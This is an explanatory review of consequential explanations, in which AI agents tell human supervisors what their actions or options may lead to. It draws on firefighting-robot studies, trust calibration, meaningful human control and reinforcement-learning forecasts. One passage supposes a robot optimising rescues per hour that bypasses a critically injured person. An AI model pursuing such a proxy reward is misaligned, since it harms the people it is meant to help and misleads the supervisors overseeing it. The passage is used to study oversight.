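# Consequential Explanations: AI Agents That Tell Human Teammates What Their Actions Will Lead To

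## Human-agent teams, trust and control: the background

A human-agent team is one or more people and one or more AI agents who depend on each other to reach a shared goal. The agent can be a physical robot or a program that supports decisions. Emergency services, hospitals and armed forces are interested in such teams because their work is often too dangerous or too much for the people available. Somebody still has to answer for what the agent does, and that person needs information from it. One kind is the consequential explanation, in which the agent states what will or may follow from an action, an instruction or each of several options. Whether such explanations help is a question about trust and control. Researchers in aviation, plant operation and the ethics of autonomous weapons had developed most of the concepts needed to study that question before anyone asked it.

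### A decision in a burning office

*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) uses a simulation modelled on the Rotterdam Fire Brigade's work with its own robot. In one case, a firefighting robot searching an office building finds a mildly injured person in a burning room. If it puts out the fire first, iron may fall from the roof and block the exit. If it evacuates the person first, the fire may spread. The robot either makes the decision itself or hands it to a human supervisor. If the robot keeps the decision, the supervisor can accept that or override it by taking the decision back.

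Present-day firefighting robots mostly have less freedom than this. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, describes a fire at a large Dutch shop on 13 May 2025, where the Limburg-Noord Fire Brigade used its robot for the first time. The robot worked from outside and then entered the building, which hazardous substances had made too dangerous for people. Firefighters steered it remotely. This gets harder as visibility drops and adds to their already heavy workload, so the brigade would like a robot that does more by itself. Firefighters would then depend on the robot for physical work in places they cannot enter. Verhagen thinks a robot should not be responsible for decisions such as which victims to rescue, so it would depend on the firefighters for those.

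A person's job changes when a robot becomes more independent. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) uses common labels for the person's role. A person "in the loop" approves everything the robot does, a person "off the loop" has no part in it, and a person "on the loop" watches and intervenes when necessary. The supervisor of the robot in the burning office is on the loop. This saves her a great deal of work, but she now has to notice the few decisions that need her among the many that the agent makes without asking.

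Suppose the robot announces that it will extinguish the fire first. To decide whether to let it, the supervisor would want to know how fast the smoke is spreading, where the fire started, what the robot has detected and missed, and what might happen in the next few minutes under either order of tasks. She is outside the room, while the robot is inside with the sensors. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) argue that without explanations from the agent, people cannot exercise control accurately or in time. They draw on a NATO research group's account of control, which requires that people can make informed choices and have enough time to make them. These requirements conflict, because reading to become better informed takes time. An explanation can therefore also do harm, and Verhagen and colleagues (2024) warn that it may overload the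 supervisor or bias her decision.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, though ordinary speech uses "trust" for both. Trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In the burning office, the person relies on the robot when she lets its decision stand. Beliefs about the agent shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow.

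How much people trust a robot often doesn't match how much they rely on it. A supervisor who distrusts the robot may leave its decision alone because she has three other messages to answer. Another may trust the robot but override it because she trusts her own judgment more. Counting overrides is therefore a poor way to measure trust, and a trust questionnaire doesn't reliably predict what people will do.

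*Trust Us*, a paper that proposes a simple model of trust in AI, compares the two definitions of trust that AI researchers cite most. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, while Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as an intention, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. In the model, a person weighs her attitude towards the agent against the risk she perceives, and forms an intention based on the two. That would explain why a supervisor whose opinion of the robot stays the same lets it pick a corridor but takes over when it picks the order of a rescue.

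People can rely on automation too much or too little. Overtrust, which means trusting a system beyond what it can do, leads to misuse. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Disuse results from distrust, when people trust a system less than its capabilities warrant. Operators in paper mills, for example, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

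Lee and See use "calibration" for the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. They refine this with resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. Both matter for the robot, which may be good at finding fires but poor at judging whether a roof will hold, or dependable in clear air but much less so in thick smoke. A supervisor with a single overall level of trust will trust it too much in one room and too little in the next. She needs trust calibration in a stricter sense, where how far she relies on the agent matches how reliable it is in the case at hand.

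### Two supervisors with the same override rate

An example with invented numbers shows why "in the case at hand" matters. An agent decides 100 times whether to extinguish or evacuate first, and gets 80 decisions right and 20 wrong. Since there are only two options, the example assumes that overriding a wrong decision makes it right and overriding a right one makes it wrong.

Anna knows that the agent is wrong about one time in five but cannot tell when, so she overrides 20 decisions at random. On average, 4 of these will be wrong and 16 right. Bram also overrides 20 decisions, but he has a fair idea of when the agent is likely to be wrong, and 16 of the ones he overrides are wrong.

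| Invented example, 100 decisions | Anna | Bram |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of wrong decisions | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong decisions that stand | 16 | 4 |
| Overrides of right decisions | 16 | 4 |
| Right decisions that stand | 64 | 76 |
| Right outcomes for the team | 68 | 92 |

The agent alone would have reached 80 right outcomes. Bram raises that to 92, and Anna lowers it to 68. Each override of a wrong decision gains one right outcome and each override of a right decision loses one, so a supervisor improves the result only if more than half of her overrides land on the agent's errors. For overrides at random there is a simple formula. If the agent is right with probability *p* and the supervisor overrides a share *r* of its decisions, the team is right with probability

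*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r* = *p* − *r*(2*p* − 1).

With *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.2, this gives 0.68. Whenever the agent is right more than half the time, more random overrides lead to worse results.

Anna and Bram both override the agent in 20 per cent of cases. On average they also look equally well calibrated, because each relies on the agent in 80 cases out of 100 and the agent is right in 80 out of 100. To see the difference, one has to check which decisions they overrode. So if a new kind of explanation changes how often people override the agent, one cannot tell from that alone whether their trust has become better calibrated.

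The 2024 paper by Verhagen and colleagues proposes a similar check, using terms from signal detection theory, but its standard is whether the robot should have kept the decision at all. A "hit" is an override when the robot had wrongly classed a morally sensitive situation as not sensitive, and a "miss" is a failure to override in that case. A "false alarm" is an override when the robot had correctly classed the situation as not sensitive, and a "correct rejection" is leaving the robot alone in that case. The paper treats misses as worse than false alarms, since a miss leaves a moral decision with a machine. The two errors are equally serious in the invented example, but they seldom would be in a real fire.

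It is also harder to say which decision is right when the decision is a moral one. Two experienced officers may disagree about whether to extinguish the fire first, and the outcome will not always show who judged better. A supervisor may also override the robot even when she expects its decision to turn out well, because she thinks a person should make that decision. Her override is then little evidence of how much she trusts the robot's competence, since it has more to do with who is in control and who will answer for the result.

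### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it stood for the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. Few of the many people who agreed with the principle could say what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to specify this in a way that would also apply to self-driving cars and other civilian machines.

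Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a human presence is not enough for meaningful control. Someone whose whole task is to press a button by reflex when a light goes on is "in the loop" but controls nothing of importance. Speed and scale make this worse, as *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out, because a person cannot effectively supervise a system that works far faster than people can follow. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system is under meaningful human control only if its behaviour responds to human reasons (tracking) and traces back to people who understand the system and are responsible for it (tracing).

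Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the facts or the reasons changed in a way that mattered morally, the system's behaviour would have to change too. A program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies illustrates how tracking can fail. It did well only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A robot could fail in the same way if it extinguished first whenever a room was fairly cool, and had done well so far because the cool rooms happened to have sound roofs. It would not be responding to the danger that the supervisor cares about.

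The relevant reasons can belong to someone other than the operator. A self-driving car that obeys the traffic rules against its driver's wishes can be tracking the reasons of the public authority that made the rules. The reasons also do not have to be good ones. A commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is to blame because of that control.

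Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world. That same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that they will answer for it but overestimate the weapon. This creates a responsibility gap, because nobody meets both requirements. The same would happen in the fire brigade if an engineer knew that the robot could not judge roofs, while the supervisor knew that she would have to explain a death but believed that the robot could judge them.

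Responsibility may also trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver is in no state to drive well at the time of the crash, but is responsible for it because they chose to drink. Similarly, responsibility for a robot accident may trace back to whoever put an untrained supervisor in charge of the robot.

Tracking is the more disputed of the two conditions. Verhagen and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that attempts to make it concrete have confused the reasons that actually move people with the reasons that should, and that some scholars would use tracing alone to decide who is responsible. Tracing also has a practical advantage, at least when applied to the supervisor, because it depends partly on what she knows while the robot is working, which an experimenter can find out by asking her.

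### Situation awareness and how to test it

Human-factors researchers had been asking pilots such questions since the 1980s, and they call the knowledge being tested situation awareness. Mica Endsley's definition, the usual one, divides it into three levels. Her chapters in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), a conference volume she edited with Garland, explain both the concept and a test for it. Level 1 is perceiving what is in the situation. The supervisor reaches it if she has registered that there is a victim in the office, that the smoke is spreading slowly and that the robot is at the door. Level 2 is understanding what the situation means for one's goals. Here, she understands that a mild injury and slow smoke leave some time. Level 3 is projecting what will happen next. At this level, she foresees that the exit may be blocked if the robot spends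 that time on the fire.

Endsley treats situation awareness as a state of knowledge, separate from the decision that follows. People who fully understand a situation can still choose badly because they lack training or good options, and people who have lost track of it can get lucky. Good awareness makes a good result more likely but does not guarantee it, so experimenters cannot infer awareness from performance and have to measure it directly.

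Her test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter first works out everything a person needs to know for the task and writes questions on all of it, at all three levels. The person then does the task in a simulator. At an unpredictable moment the simulation freezes, the displays go blank, and the person answers a selection of the questions from memory before the task resumes. Afterwards the experimenter compares the answers with the true state of the simulation at the freeze. For the burning office, the questions might be which room the victim is in, whether the temperature is above the safety threshold, and whether the fire will reach the corridor before the robot finishes.

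Much of the procedure is meant to stop participants from preparing. If freezes came at regular times or after particular events, participants would work out the pattern. If the questions always concerned one topic, participants would attend to it and neglect others, and their scores would rise only because their attention had shifted. Endsley therefore recommends freezing at random times and drawing questions at random from the full set. Participants should guess when unsure, because people also act on guesses in real work. She also advises waiting three to five minutes before the first freeze, so that people can form a picture of the situation, and leaving at least a minute between freezes.

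SAGAT's interruptions may change the behaviour under study, so Endsley suggests running half of the trials without freezes when the experimenter is also measuring performance. The method also needs a simulator that can stop, which rules out a real fire. A high score shows only that a person knew the facts when the screen went blank, not that she used them when deciding whether to override. Researchers have since adapted the method to ask about the agent as well as its surroundings, and Verhagen and colleagues asked the people supervising their simulated robots both kinds of question.

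## What a consequential explanation is, and what it is not

A consequential explanation bears most directly on the third level of situation awareness, projecting what will happen next. That can mean what the robot will do or what will become of the victim, and it can follow from the robot's own choice or from an order the supervisor gave ten minutes earlier. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, have used the idea of a consequential explanation in three different senses, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

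### Three senses of the term

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, wanted to explain the behaviour of agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Such an agent works with coordinates and reward values, which mean little to most users. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left to a goal at the top right and has to avoid traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it moves up and then right, instead of right until it hits a wall and then up. The agent replies with what it expects on its own route, for instance that it will reach the goal but pass through the forest. It uses categories that people have defined in advance, each marked as good or bad. It can also leave out whatever the two routes have in common and report only the outcomes that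 differ.

Those consequences follow from the agent's own behaviour. Zhang (2022), in *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*, instead studied the consequences of a person's instructions. Before a simulated rescue, a team leader ranks five characteristics of victims: gender, age, vital signs, distance and difficulty of rescue. She also states a preference for each, such as younger over older. The robot goes first to the victim she prefers on the top-ranked characteristic, and moves down the ranking to break ties. To show the leader what her ranking will lead to, the robot presents two victims and says, "I will rescue A".

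In the 2025 firefighting experiment by Verhagen and colleagues, the robot displays possible good and bad consequences of both options when it announces who will decide. The decisions include the one in the burning office and whether to send firefighters in to look for the source of the fire, which puts the supervisor's own colleagues in danger. The researchers wrote the consequences by hand before the study, from what they knew about the simulated tasks, so the robot does not predict them.

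| | van der Waa and colleagues (2018) | Zhang | Verhagen and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose act has the consequences | The agent's | The person's, when she ranked the characteristics | That of whoever makes the decision |
| What follows from it | Situations and outcomes along the route | The robot's choice of victim | Possible good and bad results of each option |
| Time horizon | A set number of steps | The next rescue | The aftermath of either option |
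| Odds | None: the agent reports the most likely course | None: the ranking settles the choice | None calculated |
| Comparison of options | Only if the user names an alternative | No: there are two victims but only one ranking | Always |

A leader who hears "I will rescue A" can check whether the robot has understood her ranking, but she does not learn how long B can wait. A supervisor who reads the possible results of extinguishing and evacuating learns what is at stake, but not which of the two the robot would choose. Zhang's kind of statement probably helps people predict the robot, while the kind in the firefighting experiment probably helps them decide for themselves.

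The lack of odds is a weakness in two of the three. If the robot warns that iron may fall and block the exit, the supervisor can't tell whether the chance is one in fifty or one in two, and would presumably act differently in each case. The grid agent has the opposite problem. Its world is partly random, but it can describe the most likely course of events as what *will* happen, so it might never mention a trap that it has a 40 per cent chance of falling into.

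### One decision explained in six ways

Suppose the robot has found the mildly injured person in the burning office, the smoke is spreading slowly, and the robot has decided to extinguish the fire first. It could explain this decision to the supervisor in any of the following ways. The wording is invented, but researchers use these kinds of explanation.

| Explanation by | What the robot tells the supervisor |
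|---|---|
| Consequences | If I extinguish first, iron may fall from the roof and block the exit. If I evacuate first, the fire may spread. |
| Causes | My sensors registered slow smoke, and that triggered the rule for extinguishing first. |
| Reasons | I want to get the victim out safely, and I believe the fire would cut off our way out if I left it burning. |
| Feature attribution | The slow smoke counted most towards this decision, followed by the mild injury. The temperature hardly counted. |
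| Contrast | I am extinguishing first rather than evacuating first because the victim can wait a few minutes and the fire can't. |
| Counterfactual | If the smoke had been spreading fast, I would have evacuated first. |

Only the explanation by consequences mentions that iron may block the exit. The other five give the robot's reasons for choosing to extinguish, so they leave out this drawback. A supervisor deciding whether to override the robot would want to know about the exit. But she cannot tell from the list of consequences whether the robot took into account how slowly the smoke was moving, or which of the two risks it gave more weight.

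In their experiment, Verhagen and colleagues compared consequences with feature attribution, which they regard as the more technical explanation and consequences as the more ethical one. Their robot calculated the moral sensitivity of each decision, a predicted score from 0 to 6 for how morally weighty it is. For the choice between extinguishing and evacuating first, the formula was

*M* = 2.20 + 0.31*V* − 0.41*N* − 2.22*S* + 1.73*U*.

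Here *V* is the number of victims. *N* is 1 if the smoke is spreading at normal speed, *S* is 1 if it is spreading slowly, and *U* is 1 if nobody knows where the fire started; each is otherwise 0. With one victim, slow smoke and an unknown source, the score is 2.20 + 0.31 − 2.22 + 1.73 = 2.02. With fast smoke it would be 4.24. The robot showed how far each feature had moved the score up or down from an average starting value. A supervisor could see that slow smoke had greatly lowered the score, but not what the smoke might do to the victim.

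The score was also used only to determine who would decide. The more cautious of the experiment's two robots handed a decision to the person if the score exceeded 3.5. So the feature attributions explained why the robot had kept a decision or handed it over, while the consequential explanations concerned the decision itself. Any difference in their effects could come from the type of explanation or from the different questions they answer.

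A contrastive explanation compares what happened, which philosophers call the fact, with an alternative, called the foil. It can compare their causes, the reasons for them or their consequences, so an explanation can be both contrastive and consequential, as the grid agent's are. Zhang mentions a practical difficulty with contrast, which is that a person who asks "Why this decision?" may have any of several foils in mind, and the agent has to guess which. This problem doesn't arise when there are only two options, as in the burning office.

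Counterfactuals are the easiest to confuse with consequences, because both usually contain an "if". *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that stops for pedestrians. Saying that the car would not have stopped if the pedestrians had not been crossing is a counterfactual explanation, because it changes a condition and works out what the car would have decided. Saying that the car would have run the pedestrians over if it had not stopped changes the decision and works out the result, so it states a consequence of the option the car rejected.

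Zhang's robot can give explanations that are both counterfactual and consequential. It might tell the leader that if she had put young age above gender, it would have rescued B instead of A. Zhang calls this explanation counterfactual, but it also states the consequence of a ranking the leader did not choose. Zhang's comparison of "consequential" with "counterfactual" explanations is therefore between the consequences of an actual instruction and those of a hypothetical one.

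### How people explain one another's behaviour

The six-way comparison distinguishes causes from reasons as the psychologist Bertram Malle does in his theory of everyday explanation. *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, 2000) turned the theory into a procedure for sorting explanations into four kinds.

Coders first decide whether the person explaining a behaviour sees it as intentional. If not, the explanation is a cause explanation, as when Anne yawns in a lecture because she has slept too little. If the behaviour is seen as intentional, the explanation may still cover only how the agent succeeded, as when Phoebe got all her work done because she drank a lot of coffee. The coffee is an enabling factor, since it explains why she succeeded but not why she tried. If the explanation does cover why the agent tried, coders consider what was on the agent's mind when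 forming the intention. Anything the agent took into account then is a reason, while anything that shaped those reasons without the agent thinking of it belongs to their "causal history".

Knobe and Malle illustrate this last distinction with Jessie, who punishes her son. She may well have thought, "He broke the window, so I should punish him." She may also be a tyrant, which may be why punishment came to mind, but she probably didn't think, "I am a tyrant, so I should punish him." Similarly, the choices a robot's manufacturer made years ago would be causal history.

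Reasons can be desires, beliefs or what Malle calls valuings, such as liking the music. The agent must have been at least dimly aware of them when she acted and regarded them as sensible grounds for acting. To check whether an explanation gives a reason, Malle suggests rephrasing it with the words "and that was her reason for choosing to". The rephrased sentence makes no sense if a woman has a stomach ache from eating too many cherries. She did not choose the stomach ache, so eating the cherries was a cause rather than a reason.

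The coding rules also cover explanations that refer to the future. If someone explains that a woman is sad because a man won't come back, coders record her belief that he won't, since his future absence cannot have caused her sadness. Similarly, the expectation that a fire will spread can make a robot extinguish it now, but the later spread itself cannot. In Malle's terms, a consequence explains a decision only as the content of a belief ("the fire would spread") or of a desire ("to keep the exit clear"), and only if the agent took it into account.

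This can apply to a robot, even though a robot arguably has no mind, because Malle's coders go by how the person explaining sees the behaviour. If a supervisor sees the robot as acting intentionally, she will look for reasons. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reports an argument by de Graaf and Malle that people will generally look for reasons, because they assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so expect explanations in the terms they use for people.

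### The case for explaining by purpose

Gyevnar and colleagues tested a version of this idea. In their view, explainable AI mostly produces mechanistic explanations, which trace how inputs or conditions led to an output. They suspected that people would prefer teleological explanations, which explain an action by its purpose. In a first study, 54 people watched short overhead animations of a car in traffic and explained its behaviour in their own words. The researchers told half of them that the car drove itself. In a second study, 382 other people rated the explanations.

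Raters scored explanations that answered a question about purpose higher than counterfactual ones. The best predictor of a good rating was how much an explanation seemed to be about the car's goals, desires or intentions. This was also the best predictor of whether raters felt the explanation let them judge when to trust the car. Whether the car had a human driver made no difference.

The ratings of individual explanations are less one-sided. In one scene, a car turns right and stops for two pedestrians. The explanation that it acted to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe averaged 4.8 out of 5. Another answer to the same question about purpose, that the car "just followed the directions", averaged 2.06. A mechanistic explanation, which mentioned the waiting pedestrians and the sharp turn, averaged 4.78. Giving a purpose was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high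 rating, but both of the highly rated explanations mentioned the pedestrians.

The way the researchers obtained the counterfactuals is also a problem. They asked participants to describe changes to the scene that would make the car act differently. Raters then judged these descriptions as explanations of the car's actual behavior, though the participants had not been trying to explain it. In an earlier experiment, Celar and Byrne had shown people an algorithm that judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit, and people found counterfactuals more satisfying than mechanistic explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people see a car in complex traffic as an agent with intentions, but don't see a simple rule about alcohol that way. That may be right, but the instructions could account for part of the difference. The researchers also did not check whether the raters would have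 trusted the car at the right moments, so the study does not show that purposes improve trust calibration.

One clear advantage of purposes is that they still hold when circumstances change. Someone who intends to drive home will take another route if the usual road is closed. A supervisor who knows that the robot is trying to keep the exit clear can reasonably guess what it will do in a room that neither of them has seen. She could not do that if she knew only which sensor reading had triggered which rule. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) treats purpose as one of three pillars of explaining agents, alongside causality and the conversational side of explanation.

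In the burning office, however, the purpose alone explains very little. The robot's goal is to get the victim out safely, whether it extinguishes the fire first or evacuates first. The options differ in what would happen on the way. Montese raises the related difficulty that most methods assume an agent has a single goal, when it may have several and have to rank them. A self-driving car might have the goals of changing lanes and staying safe, and give up the lane change when another car cuts in. To explain why it braked, one has to say that the two goals conflicted, which means saying what would have happened if the car had carried on.

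### Intended, foreseen and unforeseen outcomes

A purpose is a consequence that the agent acts to bring about. Consequential explanations need their own name because other consequences are also worth mentioning.

But agents also foresee results that they do not want. Suppose the robot extinguishes first although it expects that iron may block the exit. Malle's check then gives an absurd sentence: "Iron may block the exit, and that was its reason for choosing to extinguish first." The robot took the blocked exit into account but did not regard it as grounds for extinguishing first, so it is neither a purpose nor any other kind of reason. An explanation by purpose would leave it out, even though it may be the one fact that would make the supervisor override the robot. This is the best argument for treating consequential explanations as a separate kind.

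Methods that attribute purposes to agents can get such cases wrong. In the approach that Montese builds on, an analyst lists desires an agent might have and observes its behaviour. The strength of the agent's intention to fulfil a desire is the probability that it will reach the desired situation and take the desired action there. Suppose that extinguishing a fire nearly always brings down iron that blocks the exit, and that the analyst has listed "block the exit" as a desire. Whenever the robot sets out to extinguish a fire, it will seem to have a strong intention to block the exit. Montese points out that the measure mixes what the agent is trying to do with what its surroundings make likely, and proposes a second figure, the highest probability the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil the desire. This would not help here, because extinguishing the fire may well be the surest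 way to block the exit.

A different problem arises when the robot chooses a good outcome for a bad reason. Suppose it evacuates first and correctly predicts that the victim will be outside in two minutes. It chose this because its designers rewarded it for the number of rescues per hour, and people with mild injuries are quick to rescue. The supervisor finds nothing wrong with the prediction and lets the robot go ahead. In the next building, the same robot may pass a critically injured person to reach someone who can walk. She could not have foreseen this from the good consequences of the first rescue, but she could have from an honest statement of the robot's reasons. A complete forecast of consequences is therefore enough to judge a single decision, but it is a poor basis for judging the agent.

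An outcome that the robot did not foresee cannot be a purpose of its action or a reason for it. For example, the water might weaken a floor that later collapses under a rescue team. If the robot did not foresee the collapse, it could not have warned anyone about it. Afterwards it can explain that the water caused the collapse, but that does not explain why it decided to extinguish the fire.

However, the agent does not have to be the one that foresees a consequence, so a true statement about what may happen does not necessarily explain why the agent is acting as it is. In the 2025 experiment, the researchers foresaw the consequences while the robots followed fixed firefighting rules. Participants therefore read about dangers that may have had no influence on what the robot did. The grid agent raises a milder version of the same doubt, because van der Waa and colleagues allow the forecast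 to come from a separate model that the agent need not consult when it acts. The forecast is still indirectly connected to the agent's behavior, since the agent learned from rewards that depend on some of the same outcomes.

### Whether a forecast explains anything

One can object that a forecast is not an explanation. Zhang quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who defined the explanation of an event as "a quantity of information about that event's causes". Consequences come after the event, so by this definition a robot that warns of falling iron may have told the supervisor something useful, but it has not explained its decision. Montese similarly describes explanation as selecting and presenting causal factors in answer to a why-question.

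Zhang cites Lewis's definition and then introduces consequential explanations, which fit it better than they seem to. When the robot announces that it will rescue A based on the leader's ranking, it explains the coming rescue by naming a cause, the ranking. It does not explain the ranking itself, but the leader made the ranking and hardly needs the robot to explain it.

When an agent makes a decision itself, the consequences it expected may be the reason for its choice. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that a car can stop because it has computed that not stopping would be worse. The computation comes before the stop and causes it, even though the predicted collision never happens. Van der Waa and colleagues likewise think that an agent can use expected consequences as an argument for its behaviour. They criticise an earlier method, which reported the conditions under which an agent tends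 to take each action, for showing what the agent does but not why. A user who asks why the agent took one route rather than another often wants to know how the outcomes differ.

This works only if the choice really depended on those outcomes. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) shows how one might check. In its system, a language model runs what-if tests in a driving simulator to find out, for example, why a car changed lanes. When the model removes a second car from the simulation, the first car stays in its lane, so the lane change was a response to the second car. When the model leaves the second car in and keeps the first car in its lane, the result is less safe and less efficient. The user then learns that the first car changed lanes because the second had blocked its path and slowed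 it down. The forecast contributes to this explanation, but by itself it would show only that changing lanes was a good idea.

Verhagen's distinction between transparency and explainability is useful for forecasts that fail this condition. An agent is transparent if it discloses information, such as its goals or its next action, and explainable if it also clarifies that information by relating it to causes, norms or other goals. Suppose a rescue robot discloses that it intends to save all the children first. Its human teammate might conclude that there are many children in the area and few elderly people. If the robot adds that children are the most vulnerable, it clarifies the goal, so she no longer has to guess the reason for it.

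Sanneman and Shah, whose framework Verhagen discusses, count information about what a system might do next as a type of explanation, matched to the projection level of situation awareness. Verhagen disagrees, because an agent that only announces its next action is transparent but doesn't explain the action unless it also clarifies it. By this standard, "I will rescue A" is a disclosure that becomes an explanation once the robot adds that the leader cares most about distance and that A is closer than B, which is one of the combinations Zhang showed to a firefighter.

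The possible consequences of extinguishing and evacuating are harder to classify. They clarify each option by relating it to its effects, which helps the supervisor make her own decision. But they do not explain the robot's decision, so the objection is correct on that point.

The choice of word matters because people treat such statements as explanations of the robot. Verhagen notes that when an agent does not explain its behaviour, people infer its beliefs, goals and intentions themselves and can easily get them wrong. Suppose a supervisor reads that the fire may spread if the victim is rescued first, and then sees the robot start to extinguish the fire. She is likely to conclude that it is doing so to stop the fire from spreading, and will then expect it to weigh the same danger in the next room. But the robot may only be following a rule that has nothing to do with the spread of the fire,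 and that rule may have it do something else there.

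## How an agent works out the consequences it reports

In the 2025 firefighting experiment, the researchers could write the consequences by hand because they knew every decision the robots would face. A robot in a real building has to work out the consequences itself. Most published methods for doing so are for agents that learn from rewards. The methods differ in where the forecast comes from, and its source largely determines whether the forecast explains the agent's choice or only describes what may happen next.

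### What a learning agent knows

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. In the grid world of van der Waa and colleagues, the state is the agent's position plus any forest, monster or trap on the neighbouring tiles, and the actions are up, down, left and right. The agent receives a small negative reward for each step, a slightly larger one for a forest tile, a large one for a trap or the monster, and a large positive reward for the goal. The transition model gives the probability of each next state after each action. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state.

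Many agents find a policy by estimating Q-values. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = expected value of *r*₁ + *λr*₂ + *λ*²*r*₃ + …

The *r*'s are the successive rewards, and the discount factor *λ*, between 0 and 1, makes later ones count for less. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

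Take a small invented grid:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 (top) | clear | clear | goal |
| Row 3 | forest | forest | trap |
| Row 2 | clear | clear | clear |
| Row 1 (bottom) | start | forest | clear |

The agent's reward is −0.2 for moving onto a clear tile, −1 for a forest tile, −10 for the trap and +10 for the goal. Reaching the trap or the goal ends the run. Moves always succeed, and *λ* is 1. The agent has learned to go up the left side and then right along the top, crossing three clear tiles and one forest tile. Moving up from the start therefore has a value of 10 − 3 × 0.2 − 1 = 8.4. Moving right has a value of 7.6, because even the best route from there crosses two forest tiles.

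The agent can act on these two numbers, but a person can't learn anything about forests or traps from them. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, by Baier, Keane and colleagues, points out that feature attribution also doesn't show how an action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the consequences.

### Simulating the agent's route and the user's

To answer the user who suggested going right to the wall and then up, the method of van der Waa and colleagues first simulates the agent's own policy. The policy chooses an action, a transition model predicts the next state, and the process repeats for a set number of steps. If no transition model is available, a separate machine-learning model can learn one. Because the method follows only the most probable result of each move, the path can be unlikely as a whole. For example, if each of ten moves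 has a 90 per cent chance of going as intended, all ten do so only 35 per cent of the time. The paper mentions that the method could instead keep the branching paths and their probabilities.

The method then translates the path into terms people use. Classifiers, programs trained to recognise categories, turn each state into concepts such as "next to a wall". Another function predicts the outcomes of each action, such as reaching the goal or falling into a trap. Neither step changes how the agent learns, so the method works with many kinds of agent. But the agent can report only outcomes that somebody defined in advance. For example, a robot could correctly simulate a blocked exit but not report it because nobody had defined "exit blocked" as an outcome.

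Next, the user's question becomes a second policy to simulate, the foil policy. The method keeps the Q-values the agent has learned, *Q*ₜ, and adds a bonus, *Q*_I, to the actions the user asked about:

*Q*_f(*s*, *a*) = *Q*ₜ(*s*, *a*) + *Q*_I(*s*, *a*).

The simulated agent chooses the user's action only if that action's bonus exceeds the gap in value between it and the agent's own choice. At the start of the invented grid, the gap is 8.4 − 7.6 = 0.8. If each bonus is one and a half times the gap, moving right gets an extra 1.2, which raises its value to 8.8, above the 8.4 of the agent's own choice. The researchers prefer this to forcing the agent to obey the user's words exactly, because the simulated agent still chooses actions in its usual way and can depart from the suggestion if another action's value is high enough.

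| Move | Agent's policy | Foil policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to a clear tile | Right into the forest |
| 2 | Up into the forest | Right to a clear tile by the wall |
| 3 | Up to a clear tile | Up to a clear tile |
| 4 | Right to a clear tile | Up into the trap |
| 5 | Right to the goal | |

Finally, the agent fills in a template. Without a contrast, it might say, "For the next 5 actions I will mostly move up. This will bring me to the goal but also take me through the forest." With a contrast, it removes the outcomes that both paths share, here the forest, leaving "My route will bring me to the goal." This basic comparison lists only what is unique to the agent's own path, so it omits the trap on the other path. A fuller version lists the differences in both directions and adds, "Yours would take me into a trap," which is more useful to a supervisor who is thinking of overriding the agent.

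The answer also depends on a setting that the user never sees. The bonus shrinks with distance *d* from the current state by a factor of exp(−(*d*/*σ*)²), where *σ* controls how far the user's suggestion reaches. With *σ* = 10, the factor is still 0.91 on the tile below the trap, three moves from the start, and the simulated agent walks into the trap. With *σ* = 1, the factor falls to 0.37 after one move. The bonus is then too small to change the agent's choice, so the agent goes back to choosing its own moves, goes up the middle and reaches the goal through two forest tiles. Both routes now lead through forest to the goal, so the agent has no difference in outcomes to report and doesn't mention the trap.

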